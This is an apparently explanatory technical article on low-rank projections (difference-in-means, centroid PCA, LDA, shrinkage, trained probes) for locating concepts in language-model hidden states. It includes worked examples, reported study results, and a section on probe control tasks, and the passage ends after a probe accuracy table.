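# Low-rank projections for separating concepts in neural network representations

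## Hidden states, concepts and projections

A low-rank discriminative projection is a linear map that takes the long vector a neural network computes for an input and keeps only the few dimensions in which one meaning differs most reliably from another. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of trained networks, use these maps to find where a network represents a distinction, such as that between two senses of an ambiguous word or between singular and plural. The method relies on an assumption about networks that often, but not always, holds.

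### From a sentence to hidden states

A transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, first cuts a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each token in a learned table. The vector has 768 coordinates in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. A stack of layers then processes the vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other token positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that at any one position

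h(after the layer) = h(before the layer) + attention output + feed-forward output.

This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one position after one layer is a hidden state.

The word "bank" is fifth in both "She fished from the bank" and "She borrowed from the bank". If every word is one token, the embedding table supplies the same vector for "bank" in both sentences, so its two hidden states start out identical. Any later difference between them must come through attention, from "fished" or "borrowed". After some layers the two vectors have moved apart. Part of the gap reflects the sense of "bank", and the rest reflects other associations of the verbs, such as fish or debt. One pair of sentences isn't enough to separate these influences. A few hundred sentences with varied wording, grouped by the sense of "bank", can come much closer, because the sense is then the main thing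 the sentences in each group have in common.

Word order also affects what a hidden state can represent. In GPT-style models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at "bank" in "The bank was muddy" cannot reflect the word "muddy", and a researcher has to look at a later token to find its influence. BERT, an older transformer, doesn't have this limit because its attention runs in both directions. A site, meaning a full address inside a network, therefore consists of a layer, a token position and a component, which may be the residual stream or the output of a single part that feeds into it.

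### Concepts, subspaces and projections

*A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) defines a concept as the set of possible outcomes of a random variable. In practice, this means a variable with labelled values. The sense of "bank" has two values here, and profession has 28 in the collection of short biographies the paper studies.

The accuracy of a linear probe, a small classifier trained on frozen hidden states, can depend heavily on how the data are labelled. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Nanda and colleagues used linear probes to try to recover the board position from the hidden states of a network trained on records of the board game Othello. The probes reached 62 to 75% accuracy when the stones were labelled black or white, and 99%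 when the same stones were labelled "mine" or "yours". The network represented the board linearly, but in terms of whose stone it was rather than its colour.

A subspace is a flat region through the origin, such as a line, a plane, or the equivalent in more dimensions. A basis is a smallest set of vectors whose weighted sums reach every point in the subspace, and the number of vectors in it is the subspace's dimension. A concept subspace is one proposed as carrying a concept. Under the definition Naowarat and colleagues adopt, any subspace qualifies as a candidate, so tests are needed to tell good candidates from bad ones.

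Now let U be a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular to one another and have length one, so that UᵀU = I, the identity matrix. The orthogonal projection onto the subspace that these columns span is

P = UUᵀ.

Multiplying a hidden state h by Uᵀ gives k numbers, one for each basis vector, and multiplying those by U turns them back into a vector of the original length. Applying P = UUᵀ a second time changes nothing, because P² = UUᵀUUᵀ = UUᵀ = P. The rank of a linear map is the number of independent dimensions it keeps, so P has rank k. The map I − P keeps the remaining d − k dimensions of a d-dimensional space, so h = Ph + (I − P)h. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) explains that an orthogonal projection sends each vector to the closest point in the subspace.

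A made-up example in three dimensions shows what P and I − P each keep, though real hidden states never separate this cleanly. Suppose the sense of "bank" lies along u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the hidden states are (5, 0, 2) for the river sentence and (1.4, −4.8, 2) for the money sentence. Their coordinates along u are 3 and −3. Applying I − P removes this component and leaves the same remainder, (3.2, −2.4, 2), in both cases, so the two hidden states differ only in the component that P keeps.

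Hidden states are rarely centred on the origin, so researchers often subtract a mean vector b before projecting and add it back afterwards. This turns the linear subspace into an affine subspace, the set of points b + Uq for any list of coefficients q. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for concepts with many values, treats the affine subspace as the general case and the linear subspace as the special case where b is zero.

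An oblique projection also satisfies P² = P, but the part it discards is not perpendicular to the part it keeps. For example, the map that sends (a, b) to (a + b, 0) projects onto the horizontal axis and discards (−b, b), which lies on a slanted line. Applying the map a second time changes nothing. Oblique projections are useful because the coordinates of hidden states correlate with one another, so directions that are perpendicular in the raw coordinates can still be correlated. LEACE, a method for removing a concept from hidden states, uses P = W⁻¹UUᵀW, where W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the space so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and all directions have equal variance. Applying P means changing to the whitened coordinates, projecting orthogonally there, and changing back.

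### The linear subspace hypothesis and its exceptions

A projection can isolate a concept only if the network represents that concept in a linear subspace. The linear subspace hypothesis is the assumption that some linear subspace of the network's representation space contains all the information about a concept such as grammatical number. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) credits the hypothesis to Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016), who studied word vectors, an older technique that assigns each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence. Mikolov and colleagues had found in 2013 that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if gender were a direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for a subspace that held most of the gender bias in such vectors and removed it.

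Earlier work on mitigating gender bias in word vectors assumed that the bias lies in a linear subspace. Vargas and Cotterell (2020) tested this assumption in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* by building a non-linear version of the earlier method, and found that a linear subspace does capture gender bias well. Results on word analogies have held up less well. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, reportedly scored 75% on analogy questions such as "man is to king as woman is to what?", but below 30% on BATS, a larger set of questions, as Lee and colleagues note.

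The strong form of the related linear representation hypothesis holds that every feature a network uses has its own direction, and the weak form holds that some features do. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges the strong form almost certainly false for transformer language models, but accepts that many features can each be approximated by a direction over a useful range. Lee and colleagues object that the weak form can't be refuted, because a defender can always reply that the hypothesis doesn't cover the feature in the counterexample. They ask instead for claims about a named model, location, feature and dataset.

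Some of the known exceptions weaken the subspace version more than others. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in calendar order around a circle, and do the same with the months. The paper notes that a circle needs a plane rather than a single direction, so a rank-2 projection keeps all of it. In a further experiment, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B solved problems such as "Two days from Monday is" while the researchers moved the hidden state for one day to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this had almost the same effect on the answer as replacing the entire hidden state.

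Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved hidden states around the circle at constant speed, starting from an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. In web text, after subtracting the shift that context gives to all seven days alike, they found that the hidden states fell into seven clusters with little between them. The plane is real enough, but a point halfway from Monday to Tuesday does not appear to represent anything. Weekdays are a discrete concept, and a continuous one such as colour might behave differently.

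*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, for which it must track the number of characters since the last line break. The average hidden states for counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. Replacing the hidden state's component in those six dimensions with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line. Here too the concept occupies a subspace, with a rank of six. A linear regression on the hidden states predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, so a researcher who relied on the regression alone could have wrongly concluded that the rank was one.

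Representations based on magnitude violate the linear representation hypothesis. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, to repeat up to nine random symbols. The smallest networks stored every symbol in the same directions but at a different scale for each position in the sequence, like the layers of an onion. A projection cannot separate the positions because they all share the same directions. In networks with 48 or 64 hidden units, exchanging linear subspaces between inputs produced the right sequence essentially 0% of the time, while an intervention that rescaled symbols by position succeeded 83 to 87% of the time. With 1,024 units, the linear exchange worked every time. The evidence that non-linear storage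 is possible is strong for tiny recurrent networks on an artificial task, but it does not show how common such storage is in large transformers.

### Why few dimensions, and which ones

Low-rank projections are easier to inspect and have fewer parameters to overfit. Researchers can plot two or three coordinates to see which sentences fall on the wrong side of a boundary, which is impractical with 4,096. A linear classifier for 28 professions on a 768-dimensional hidden state has 21,504 weights, but projecting the hidden state to three dimensions first reduces the total to 2,388. Naowarat and colleagues found that profession was slightly easier to predict from its estimated subspace in BERT than from the full vector, because a classifier with fewer inputs generalised better to new biographies.

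Low rank gives only limited protection against spurious separations, so it does not replace testing on fresh data. A classifier for two senses uses only one direction, but that direction has 4,096 adjustable weights. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any labelling of up to 4,097 points in general position, even if the labels are assigned at random.

The stronger reason is that a low-rank claim is easier to refute. If the claim is only that the hidden state contains the sense of "bank", the sense could be anywhere in 4,096 dimensions. Claiming that it lies in one specific dimension implies that the other 4,095 should be of little use for predicting it, which a researcher can test.

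Principal component analysis (PCA) is often the wrong tool for choosing dimensions to separate concepts. It finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most, without using labels. The variance along any direction is the sum of the variance between classes and the variance within them, and PCA gives both equal weight. Discriminative methods use labels to favour separation between classes. For example, linear discriminant analysis (LDA) maximises the between-class variance relative to the within-class variance.

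PCA can discard the concept a researcher wants to study. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock hours and seven days, and applied PCA to the hidden states at the day's name. Differences between hours accounted for 99% of the variance in the first component, while the weekday circle lay in the second and third. A rank-1 PCA projection would therefore have kept the time and lost almost everything about the day. Researchers can still use PCA to study a labelled concept by applying it to class averages instead of individual hidden states, as Gurnee and colleagues did with their 150 character counts.

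### Three meanings of "localise"

Saying that the sense of "bank" is localised at the token "bank" after layer 12 could mean that the concept is decodable there, meaning that a classifier trained on hidden states from that site predicts the sense in new sentences. Lee and colleagues call this representation formation and define it as the existence of a linear map whose average error on a stated distribution of inputs stays within a set tolerance.

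It could also mean that the concept occupies a particular subspace at that site. This claim needs evidence from both inside and outside the subspace. In BERT, Naowarat and colleagues obtained two different subspaces for gender from two estimation methods, and each predicted gender just as well as the full vector did. A subspace that predicts a concept well is therefore not necessarily the only one that does. Correlations in language complicate the test outside the subspace. Guerner and colleagues imagine a corpus in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Even after a researcher removes exactly the right direction for number, the identity of the verb still fully determines the number. Removing all information about number would require removing the verb's identity too.

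Finally, it could mean that the model uses the subspace, so that changing the hidden state there changes the output as a change of sense would. Showing this requires an intervention, such as an interchange intervention, which replaces part of the hidden state for one input with the same part from another input. A subspace can be present even when the model makes little use of it. GPT-2's hidden states contain the circle of weekdays, yet GPT-2 solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems that Engels and colleagues set.

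Time of day in Llama 3.1 8B is a more controlled case. Engels and colleagues found in Mistral 7B that phrases like "very late on Monday" shift the hidden state around the circle towards Tuesday, which suggests that position on the circle encodes the hour. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift in Llama, but it was small, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. They then pushed hidden states up to halfway towards the neighbouring day and asked the model to complete sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The predicted hour moved by less than 0.02 hours. A push of equal size along the part of the early-to-late difference that lies off the circle moved it by one to two hours.

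## Projections computed from class means and covariances

Some discriminative projections need no iterative training. A researcher records hidden states at one site, groups them by label and applies a formula to the group means. Some formulas also use the covariance, a matrix of how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Using the covariance can separate the classes much better, but it is hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions.

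### Directions from the means alone

For a concept with two values, the simplest choice is the difference in means,

Δ = μ₁ − μ₀.

The difference between class means, Δ, is the average hidden state over one class minus the average over the other. For "bank", the classes could be sentences where the word refers to a river and sentences where it refers to money. Dividing Δ by its length gives a unit vector u, and P = uuᵀ is the rank-1 projection onto that direction. Researchers also add Δ to hidden states to steer a model towards a concept.

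Centroid PCA extends the idea to K classes. It subtracts the overall mean from each class mean (centroid) and applies PCA to the K differences. Averaging cancels variation within a class, as long as other properties are balanced across the classes. In the sentences that paired clock hours with weekdays, for example, averaging each day over the same 22 hours would remove the hour from the comparison. With two classes, both centroids lie on one line through the overall mean, so centroid PCA returns the direction of Δ.

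The covariance estimator starts from the labels. It codes each label as K numbers, with a 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere, and computes the covariance between these numbers and the hidden states. Naowarat and colleagues take it from work by Shao and colleagues (2023), who used it to remove gender and demographic information from BERT. The column for class k works out as

π_k(μ_k − μ),

where π_k is the share of examples in class k and μ is the overall mean. These columns span exactly the same subspace as the centred centroids. The only difference is that common classes weigh more, which matters if the researcher keeps fewer dimensions than the subspace has.

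### From Fisher's ratio to LDA

None of these methods accounts for how widely the examples of a class scatter around their mean. A direction with a large gap between means is a poor choice if the scatter along it is even larger. LDA takes both the gap and the scatter into account. *Fisher and Kernel Fisher Discriminant Analysis* (Ghojogh, Karray and Crowley, 2019) traces the method to a 1936 paper by Ronald Fisher.

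Two matrices describe the scatter. With n_k examples in class k,

S_B = Σ_k n_k(μ_k − μ)(μ_k − μ)ᵀ

S_W = Σ_k Σ_(i in class k) (h_i − μ_k)(h_i − μ_k)ᵀ.

A direction w turns each hidden state h into a score wᵀh. The number wᵀS_B w measures how far apart the class means lie on that score, and wᵀS_W w measures how far examples stray from the mean of their own class. Fisher's ratio divides one by the other:

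J(w) = wᵀS_B w / wᵀS_W w.

Doubling w multiplies the top and bottom by four and leaves J unchanged, so the length of w is free. Fixing it by requiring wᵀS_W w = 1 leaves only wᵀS_B w to maximise. The standard tool for a maximum under a constraint is a Lagrange multiplier λ, which gives

L = wᵀS_B w − λ(wᵀS_W w − 1).

Setting the derivative, 2S_B w − 2λS_W w, to zero yields

S_B w = λS_W w.

This is a generalised eigenvalue problem, as *Eigenvalue and Generalized Eigenvalue Problems* (2019) sets out. Multiplying both sides by wᵀ shows that λ = J(w), so each eigenvalue is the Fisher ratio of its own eigenvector. The best single direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and the r eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the best r-dimensional subspace. The scores along these eigenvectors are uncorrelated within classes, but the eigenvectors are usually not perpendicular,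 so constructing an orthogonal projection UUᵀ requires first finding an orthonormal basis for their span.

K classes give at most K − 1 useful directions. Because μ is the weighted average of the class means, the deviations satisfy Σ_k n_k(μ_k − μ) = 0, so any K − 1 of them determine the other. S_B therefore has rank at most K − 1, and every further eigenvector has a Fisher ratio of zero. Two senses of "bank" give one direction, and 28 professions give at most 27. Centroid PCA and the covariance estimator use the same deviations, so they have the same limit. A network could still spread a two-valued concept over several dimensions, but these methods would find at most one.

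With two classes there is a shortcut. S_B is then a multiple of ΔΔᵀ, so S_B w is a multiple of Δ whatever w is. The eigenvalue equation says that S_W w must point along Δ too, which means

w ∝ Σ_W⁻¹Δ,

where Σ_W is the within-class covariance, S_W divided by the number of examples.

### A worked example

Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, the mean difference is Δ = (2, 1), and the within-class covariance is diag(9, 1), so that the first coordinate has variance 9, the second has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Both classes are Gaussian and equally frequent. A classifier that projects onto w and puts its threshold halfway between the class means has accuracy

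Φ( |wᵀΔ| / (2√(wᵀΣ_W w)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The fraction counts how many standard deviations separate each class mean from the threshold.

Ordinary PCA uses the total covariance. Each class mean lies half of Δ from the overall mean, so the total covariance is Σ_W + ¼ΔΔᵀ, with rows (10, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.25). Its largest eigenvalue is about 10.03, with an eigenvector near (1, 0.057), which lies almost entirely along the noisy first coordinate. Along that direction the means are 2.057 apart and the standard deviation is 3.001, so the accuracy is Φ(0.343), or about 63%.

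The difference in means gives w = (2, 1). The gap is 2·2 + 1·1 = 5, and the within-class variance is 4·9 + 1·1 = 37, so the standard deviation is 6.083. The accuracy is Φ(5/12.17) = Φ(0.411), or about 66%.

For LDA, Σ_W⁻¹Δ = (2/9, 1), which points along (2, 9). The gap between the projected means is 4 + 9 = 13, and the variance is 4·9 + 81·1 = 117, so the standard deviation is 10.817. The accuracy is Φ(13/21.63) = Φ(0.601), about 73%. The first coordinate has twice the mean difference of the second, but its variance is nine times as large, so LDA gives it the smaller weight.

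*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) notes that the best possible classifier uses the LDA direction when the classes are Gaussian and share a covariance. If the covariances differ, the LDA direction is no longer guaranteed to be optimal. In the extreme case, where two classes have the same mean and differ only in spread, S_B is zero and none of the methods in this section finds a direction that separates them.

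Rescaling gives the same result. Dividing the first coordinate by 3 makes the within-class variance 1 in every direction and changes the mean difference to (2/3, 1), which is then the best direction. Writing the score in the original coordinates divides the first weight by 3 again, which gives (2/9, 1).

### When the difference in means is enough

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* points out that the difference in means, Δ, has the same direction as the LDA solution if the within-class scatter is isotropic (equal in all directions). Σ_W is then a multiple of the identity matrix, so multiplying Δ by Σ_W⁻¹ changes only its length.

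In *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) show that, for an invertible S_W, the directions of Δ and S_W⁻¹Δ coincide if and only if Δ is an eigenvector of S_W. If S_W Δ = cΔ, then S_W⁻¹Δ = Δ/c, which points the same way as Δ. Conversely, if S_W⁻¹Δ is a multiple of Δ, multiplying both sides by S_W shows that Δ is an eigenvector. In the example, a mean difference of (2, 0) or (0, 1) would have satisfied the condition, although the scatter is far from isotropic.

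The lemma also gives a lower bound of 1/κ on the cosine of the angle between the two directions, where κ is the condition number of S_W, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. Here κ = 9, so the bound is 0.11, while the true cosine between (2, 1) and (2, 9) is 0.63. The Kantorovich inequality gives a tighter bound of 2√κ/(1 + κ), which is 0.6 here but falls to 0.02 when κ is 10,000. For hidden states whose variances differ that much, neither bound rules out directions that are almost perpendicular.

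Pham and colleagues add that replacing S_W with S_W + γI lowers the condition number and brings the directions closer together. This is true, but the directions move closer because the added term pulls LDA towards the difference in means, whatever the data look like.

The LDA direction is also harder to interpret as the place where a concept lies. For example, if two coordinates have variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and the class means differ by Δ = (1, 0), LDA chooses the direction (1, −0.8). The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, but subtracting a multiple of it cancels some of the noise it shares with the first. This raises accuracy from 69%, using the first coordinate alone, to 80%. A large weight on a coordinate can therefore mean that it helps to read the concept from other coordinates.

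Sadeghi and Becker describe this as the difference between a filter, used to read a concept, and the pattern along which the classes differ. Multiplying the LDA direction, which is the filter, by the total covariance recovers the pattern. In the main example, (2, 9) becomes (24.5, 12.25), which is parallel to Δ. Removing the (2, 9) component from the hidden states would leave part of the mean difference, because (2, 9) itself is not parallel to Δ.

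How much the covariance helps on real hidden states depends on the concept. Naowarat and colleagues estimated subspaces for gender and profession in BERT, and for phones (individual speech sounds) and speakers in HuBERT, a transformer for speech. They then trained linear probes on each subspace and measured accuracy on held-out data, in per cent:

| Concept | Most frequent class | Centroid PCA | Covariance estimator | LDA | Full hidden state |
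|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 53.5 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.3 | 99.1 |
| Profession | 30.0 | 72.2 | 72.0 | 76.0 | 74.7 |
| Phone | 7.8 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| Speaker | 2.7 | 18.1 | 18.0 | 48.8 | 79.9 |

The accuracies of centroid PCA and the covariance estimator differ by at most 0.2 points, as expected, since the two methods span nearly the same subspace. LDA is no more accurate than they are for gender, but it is four to six points more accurate for profession and phones and about 30 points more accurate for speakers. The speaker test is the hardest because the subspace was estimated from 40 speakers and the probe was trained and tested on 40 others. A plausible reason for LDA's lead on speakers is that most of the variation within one speaker's recordings comes from the sounds being spoken, and LDA avoids the directions of that variation. Consistent with this, a probe identified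 the phone 61% of the time from centroid PCA's speaker subspace, compared with 12% from LDA's. LEACE, which adds whitening to the covariance estimator, matched LDA's accuracy to within 0.1 points on all four concepts.

### When examples are scarce

The example used the true covariance. In practice a researcher has to estimate it, and the estimate for a 4,096-dimensional hidden state has more than eight million distinct entries. Its rank is at most n − K for n examples in K classes, so with 500 sentences and two senses of "bank", the estimated within-class variance is exactly zero in at least 3,598 independent directions. The estimated matrix is therefore singular and has no inverse Σ_W⁻¹.

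The formula fails, and Fisher's ratio is infinite along any zero-variance direction in which the class means differ. Sadeghi and Becker show that if λI is added to Σ_W and λ then shrinks to zero, the direction tends to the part of Δ that lies outside the span of the within-class deviations. All training examples of one class then get the same score, and the two classes separate perfectly, but only because there are too few sentences.

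Having more examples than dimensions does not fully solve the problem. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and there are twice as many examples as dimensions. The Marčenko–Pastur law, a result on the eigenvalues of large random matrices, predicts that the estimated variances will range from about 0.09 to 2.9. The estimated covariance then has a condition number of about 34, although the true value is 1. Inverting it multiplies the directions with the lowest estimated variance by almost 12, though their estimates are low only by chance. The discriminant eigenvalues are too large for the same reason.

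The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance towards an isotropic one. *Randomized Iterative Algorithms for Fisher Discriminant Analysis* (2018) describes this kind of regularised discriminant analysis as a popular alternative in fields such as face recognition and gene-expression analysis, where measurements far outnumber samples. For two classes, it gives

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δ.

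When λ is very large, the direction is close to the difference in means, and as λ falls it moves towards LDA. In the worked example, the average variance per dimension is τ = (9 + 1)/2 = 5. Setting λ = 5 gives (2/14, 1/6), which points along (6, 7) and classifies 69% correctly, compared with 66% for the difference in means and 73% for LDA. Shrinkage lowers accuracy relative to LDA in this example because the covariance is exact. When the covariance is a noisy estimate, shrinkage can raise accuracy on new data.

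The effect of λ depends on the scale of the hidden states. Sadeghi and Becker found that the average variance, τ, was about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma 3 12B. Setting λ = 1 would therefore add a hundred times the average variance in Llama, giving a result close to the difference in means, but would have a negligible effect in Gemma. For this reason, they report λ in multiples of τ. Two standard formulas, Ledoit–Wolf and oracle approximating shrinkage (OAS), choose the amount of shrinkage from the data. They are designed to estimate the covariance matrix accurately, but a different amount may separate the classes better, so it is still worth checking several values on held-out examples.

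Another remedy is to project the hidden states onto the centroid subspace first and run LDA inside it. For a concept with ten values, the subspace has at most nine dimensions, and a 9 × 9 covariance is easy to estimate from a few hundred examples. However, LDA can then no longer use coordinates outside the subspace to cancel noise. With two classes, the subspace is a single line, so LDA inside it can only return the difference in means. In the worked example, projecting first would lose the entire improvement from 66% to 73%. This approach makes more sense for concepts with many values.

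Neither remedy shows how many of the K − 1 directions are real, because the centroids of randomly chosen groups also differ. The squared distance between the mean of 30 random hidden states and the overall mean averages one thirtieth of the total variance, and PCA will find a leading direction among such differences. A permutation test measures this effect. The researcher shuffles the labels, keeping the class sizes, recomputes the eigenvalues, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The first direction counts as real if its eigenvalue exceeds, say, the 99th percentile of the first eigenvalues from the shuffled data. The researcher then compares the second eigenvalue with the second eigenvalues from the shuffled data, and so on until one fails.

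### 108 concepts in two-digit arithmetic

*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad et al., 2026) applied all of these steps to addition and multiplication of numbers from 0 to 99. It used GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, whose hidden states all have 4,096 coordinates, and read the residual stream at the final "=" of the prompt after five layers. The initial data covered all 10,000 additions and the 3,023 multiplications whose answer is a single token in all three models. Keeping only the problems each model solved left between 7,718 and 9,963 additions and about 2,800 multiplications per model.

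The paper tests 108 concepts, including the digits of each operand, carries, partial products, and the parity of the answer. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the units partial product is 3 × 7 = 21, the units carry is 2, and the units digit of the answer is 1. A concept's value was included only if at least 30 solved problems had that value. Three models, five layers and 108 concepts make 1,620 combinations, which the paper calls cells. Two further versions of the analysis, one with the direction of the answer token removed and one with every hidden state scaled to length one, bring the total to 4,860.

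For each cell, Kumar and colleagues computed the centred centroids, weighted each by the square root of its share of the problems, and found their principal directions. They kept the directions that passed a permutation test with 1,000 shuffles at the 99th percentile. They then ran LDA inside the resulting subspace, with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage whenever there were fewer than ten problems per dimension. They used this LDA to check each direction, with another permutation test and the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier on held-out problems, and did not change the subspace. They also ran LDA in all 4,096 dimensions with OAS shrinkage to see whether the leading directions agreed. They did not interpret the eigenvalues from this second run, because sampling noise inflates them when there are only 0.7 to 2.4 problems per dimension.

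On the unaltered hidden states, 1,445 of the 1,620 cells (89%) had at least one real direction. Most of the others lacked enough data to test, and only 20 of the 1,465 cells tested failed the permutation test. The median rank was nine, the maximum for a concept with ten values, such as a digit.

This high pass rate is weak evidence about what the models compute. The test checks only whether the centroids differ by more than chance, and because the hidden state at "=" reflects the operands, the centroids will differ for almost any function of the operands. Even labels that divide the numbers 0 to 99 into two arbitrary groups would probably pass, since they depend on the first operand, and shuffling them across thousands of problems removes that dependence.

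The subspaces also overlapped heavily. For about 80% of concept pairs in addition and 90% in multiplication, the closest directions of the two subspaces were closer than expected by chance. Some of this overlap follows from arithmetic. The units partial product determines the units digit of the answer, so the centroid for each answer digit is a weighted average of partial-product centroids. The answer digit's subspace must therefore lie within the span of those centroids, whether or not the network represents the digit separately.

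The researchers tried to separate a concept from related ones by fitting a shape to it. Inside each subspace, they compared several curves by marginal likelihood, a score that rewards fit and penalises flexibility. A ribbon, which is a helix whose radius changes with the value, scored highest in 1,208 of 1,457 fits, and a torus, which combines two circles with different periods, scored highest in 230. They then projected out the subspaces of related concepts listed in advance and fitted the shape again. They attributed a shape to the concept itself only if its advantage over a smooth baseline curve grew after this removal. That happened in 253 of 1,330 cells (19%), and in none of the 217 cells for answer digits and carries.

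The 19% figure depends on a strict rule that counts a shape as inherited from another concept if it loses some of its advantage after the removal, even if it remains clear. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the removal can also delete directions that belong to the concept itself, and that omitting a related concept from the list can make an inherited shape look like the concept's own.

Finally, they replaced the part of the hidden state inside each subspace with its average. This lowered accuracy by an average of 12.6 percentage points over the 1,330 cells. Replacing only the part along the directions that the fitted shape occupies, at most five, lowered it by 7.7 points, or 61% as much. The effect varied widely between layers. For the main concepts in GPT-J addition, removing the whole subspace lowered accuracy by 53 points at layer 14 but by less than two at layer 4, although nearly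 all of those concepts had passed the permutation test at every layer. The intervention changed only the "=" position, so after a change at layer 4, later layers could still get the operands from earlier tokens.

Only 46 of the 1,330 cells passed every test, including the strictest grade for the shape and a minimum effect on the model's score for the right answer. One was the sum of the two tens digits in GPT-J at layer 20. Its ribbon became clearer after the researchers removed both digits, and averaging out its subspace lowered accuracy by 56.6 points. Across all cells, however, those with their own shape were about as likely to reach the minimum effect (41%) as those with an inherited one (42%). The effects may also be somewhat overstated, because they were compared with the effects of removing random subspaces of the same rank. Those subspaces hold a very small share of the variance,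 so removing them disturbs the hidden state far less than removing the directions along which the centroids differ most.

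## Low-rank projections trained as probes

Centroid PCA and LDA use only class means and covariances, so they cannot find a concept whose classes have the same mean. The alternative is to train the projection by gradient descent, together with a classifier that predicts the label from the projected representation. This avoids inverting a covariance matrix and allows the classifier to be non-linear. However, the researcher has to make more choices, most importantly the rank, and the classifier is more likely to reach high accuracy for the wrong reason.

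### Training a projection and a classifier together

The researcher records labelled hidden states at one site and leaves the network frozen. A matrix B with d rows and k columns compresses each hidden state h to k numbers, z = Bᵀh. A classifier turns these into one score for each of the K classes. In the linear version the scores are

s = Az + c,

where A has K rows and k columns. The softmax function converts the scores to probabilities, p_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_m exp(s_m), and the loss is −log p for the correct class, averaged over the training examples. Gradient descent repeatedly changes A, B and c by a small step that lowers the loss. For a single example, the gradient with respect to B is

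h(p − y)ᵀA,

where y is 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Each step therefore changes the columns of B by multiples of the hidden state, in proportion to the classifier's error. Examples that the probe already classifies confidently have almost no effect, whereas in LDA every example counts towards the means and the covariance.

The individual columns of B have no meaning, because mixing them with any invertible k × k matrix and undoing the mixing in A leaves every score unchanged. Only their span matters, so the researcher computes an orthonormal basis U for that span and uses P = UUᵀ as the projection.

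If the classifier is linear, the projection and the classifier multiply into a single matrix W = ABᵀ of rank at most k. Adding the same vector to every row of W changes all the scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so K classes never need more than K − 1 dimensions, the same limit as in LDA. If two classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, their log odds are linear in h with weights Σ_W⁻¹Δ, which is the LDA direction. Logistic regression, the two-class version of this probe, therefore approaches that direction as the amount of data grows.

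A multilayer perceptron (MLP) applies a linear map, sets negative values to zero and applies a second linear map, so its boundaries can be curved. Suppose one class of hidden states clusters around a point and the other forms a ring around it in the same plane. The classes have the same mean, so LDA finds no direction that separates them, and no straight line does either. An MLP can separate them by their distance from the centre if the projection keeps both dimensions. Projecting onto one dimension would make part of the ring overlap the cluster. The concept therefore has rank two even though it has only two values, and a linear probe could not reveal this.

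### How a probe can succeed without the concept

A linear classifier can separate arbitrary labels even when the examples outnumber the dimensions. By Cover's counting theorem, a linear classifier in 4,096 dimensions can fit half of all possible two-class labellings of 8,194 points in general position. Training at low rank doesn't prevent this for two classes, because the boundary between them uses only one direction. Reducing the dimension of the hidden states without using the labels does help. With 80 PCA dimensions, the classifier can fit half of all labellings for only 162 points.

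Testing on new sentences shows whether a probe has memorised its training examples, but not whether it has memorised a tag for each word. "The" is always a determiner, so a probe that can identify the word and has memorised its tag will label it correctly in every new sentence, even if the hidden state represents nothing about parts of speech.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set as the real task and keeps that label wherever the word appears. The network cannot have learned labels that the researchers invented afterwards, so a probe can beat chance only by identifying the word and memorising its label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The experiment used the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language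 model that preceded BERT, and 45 part-of-speech tags. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no rank limit | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

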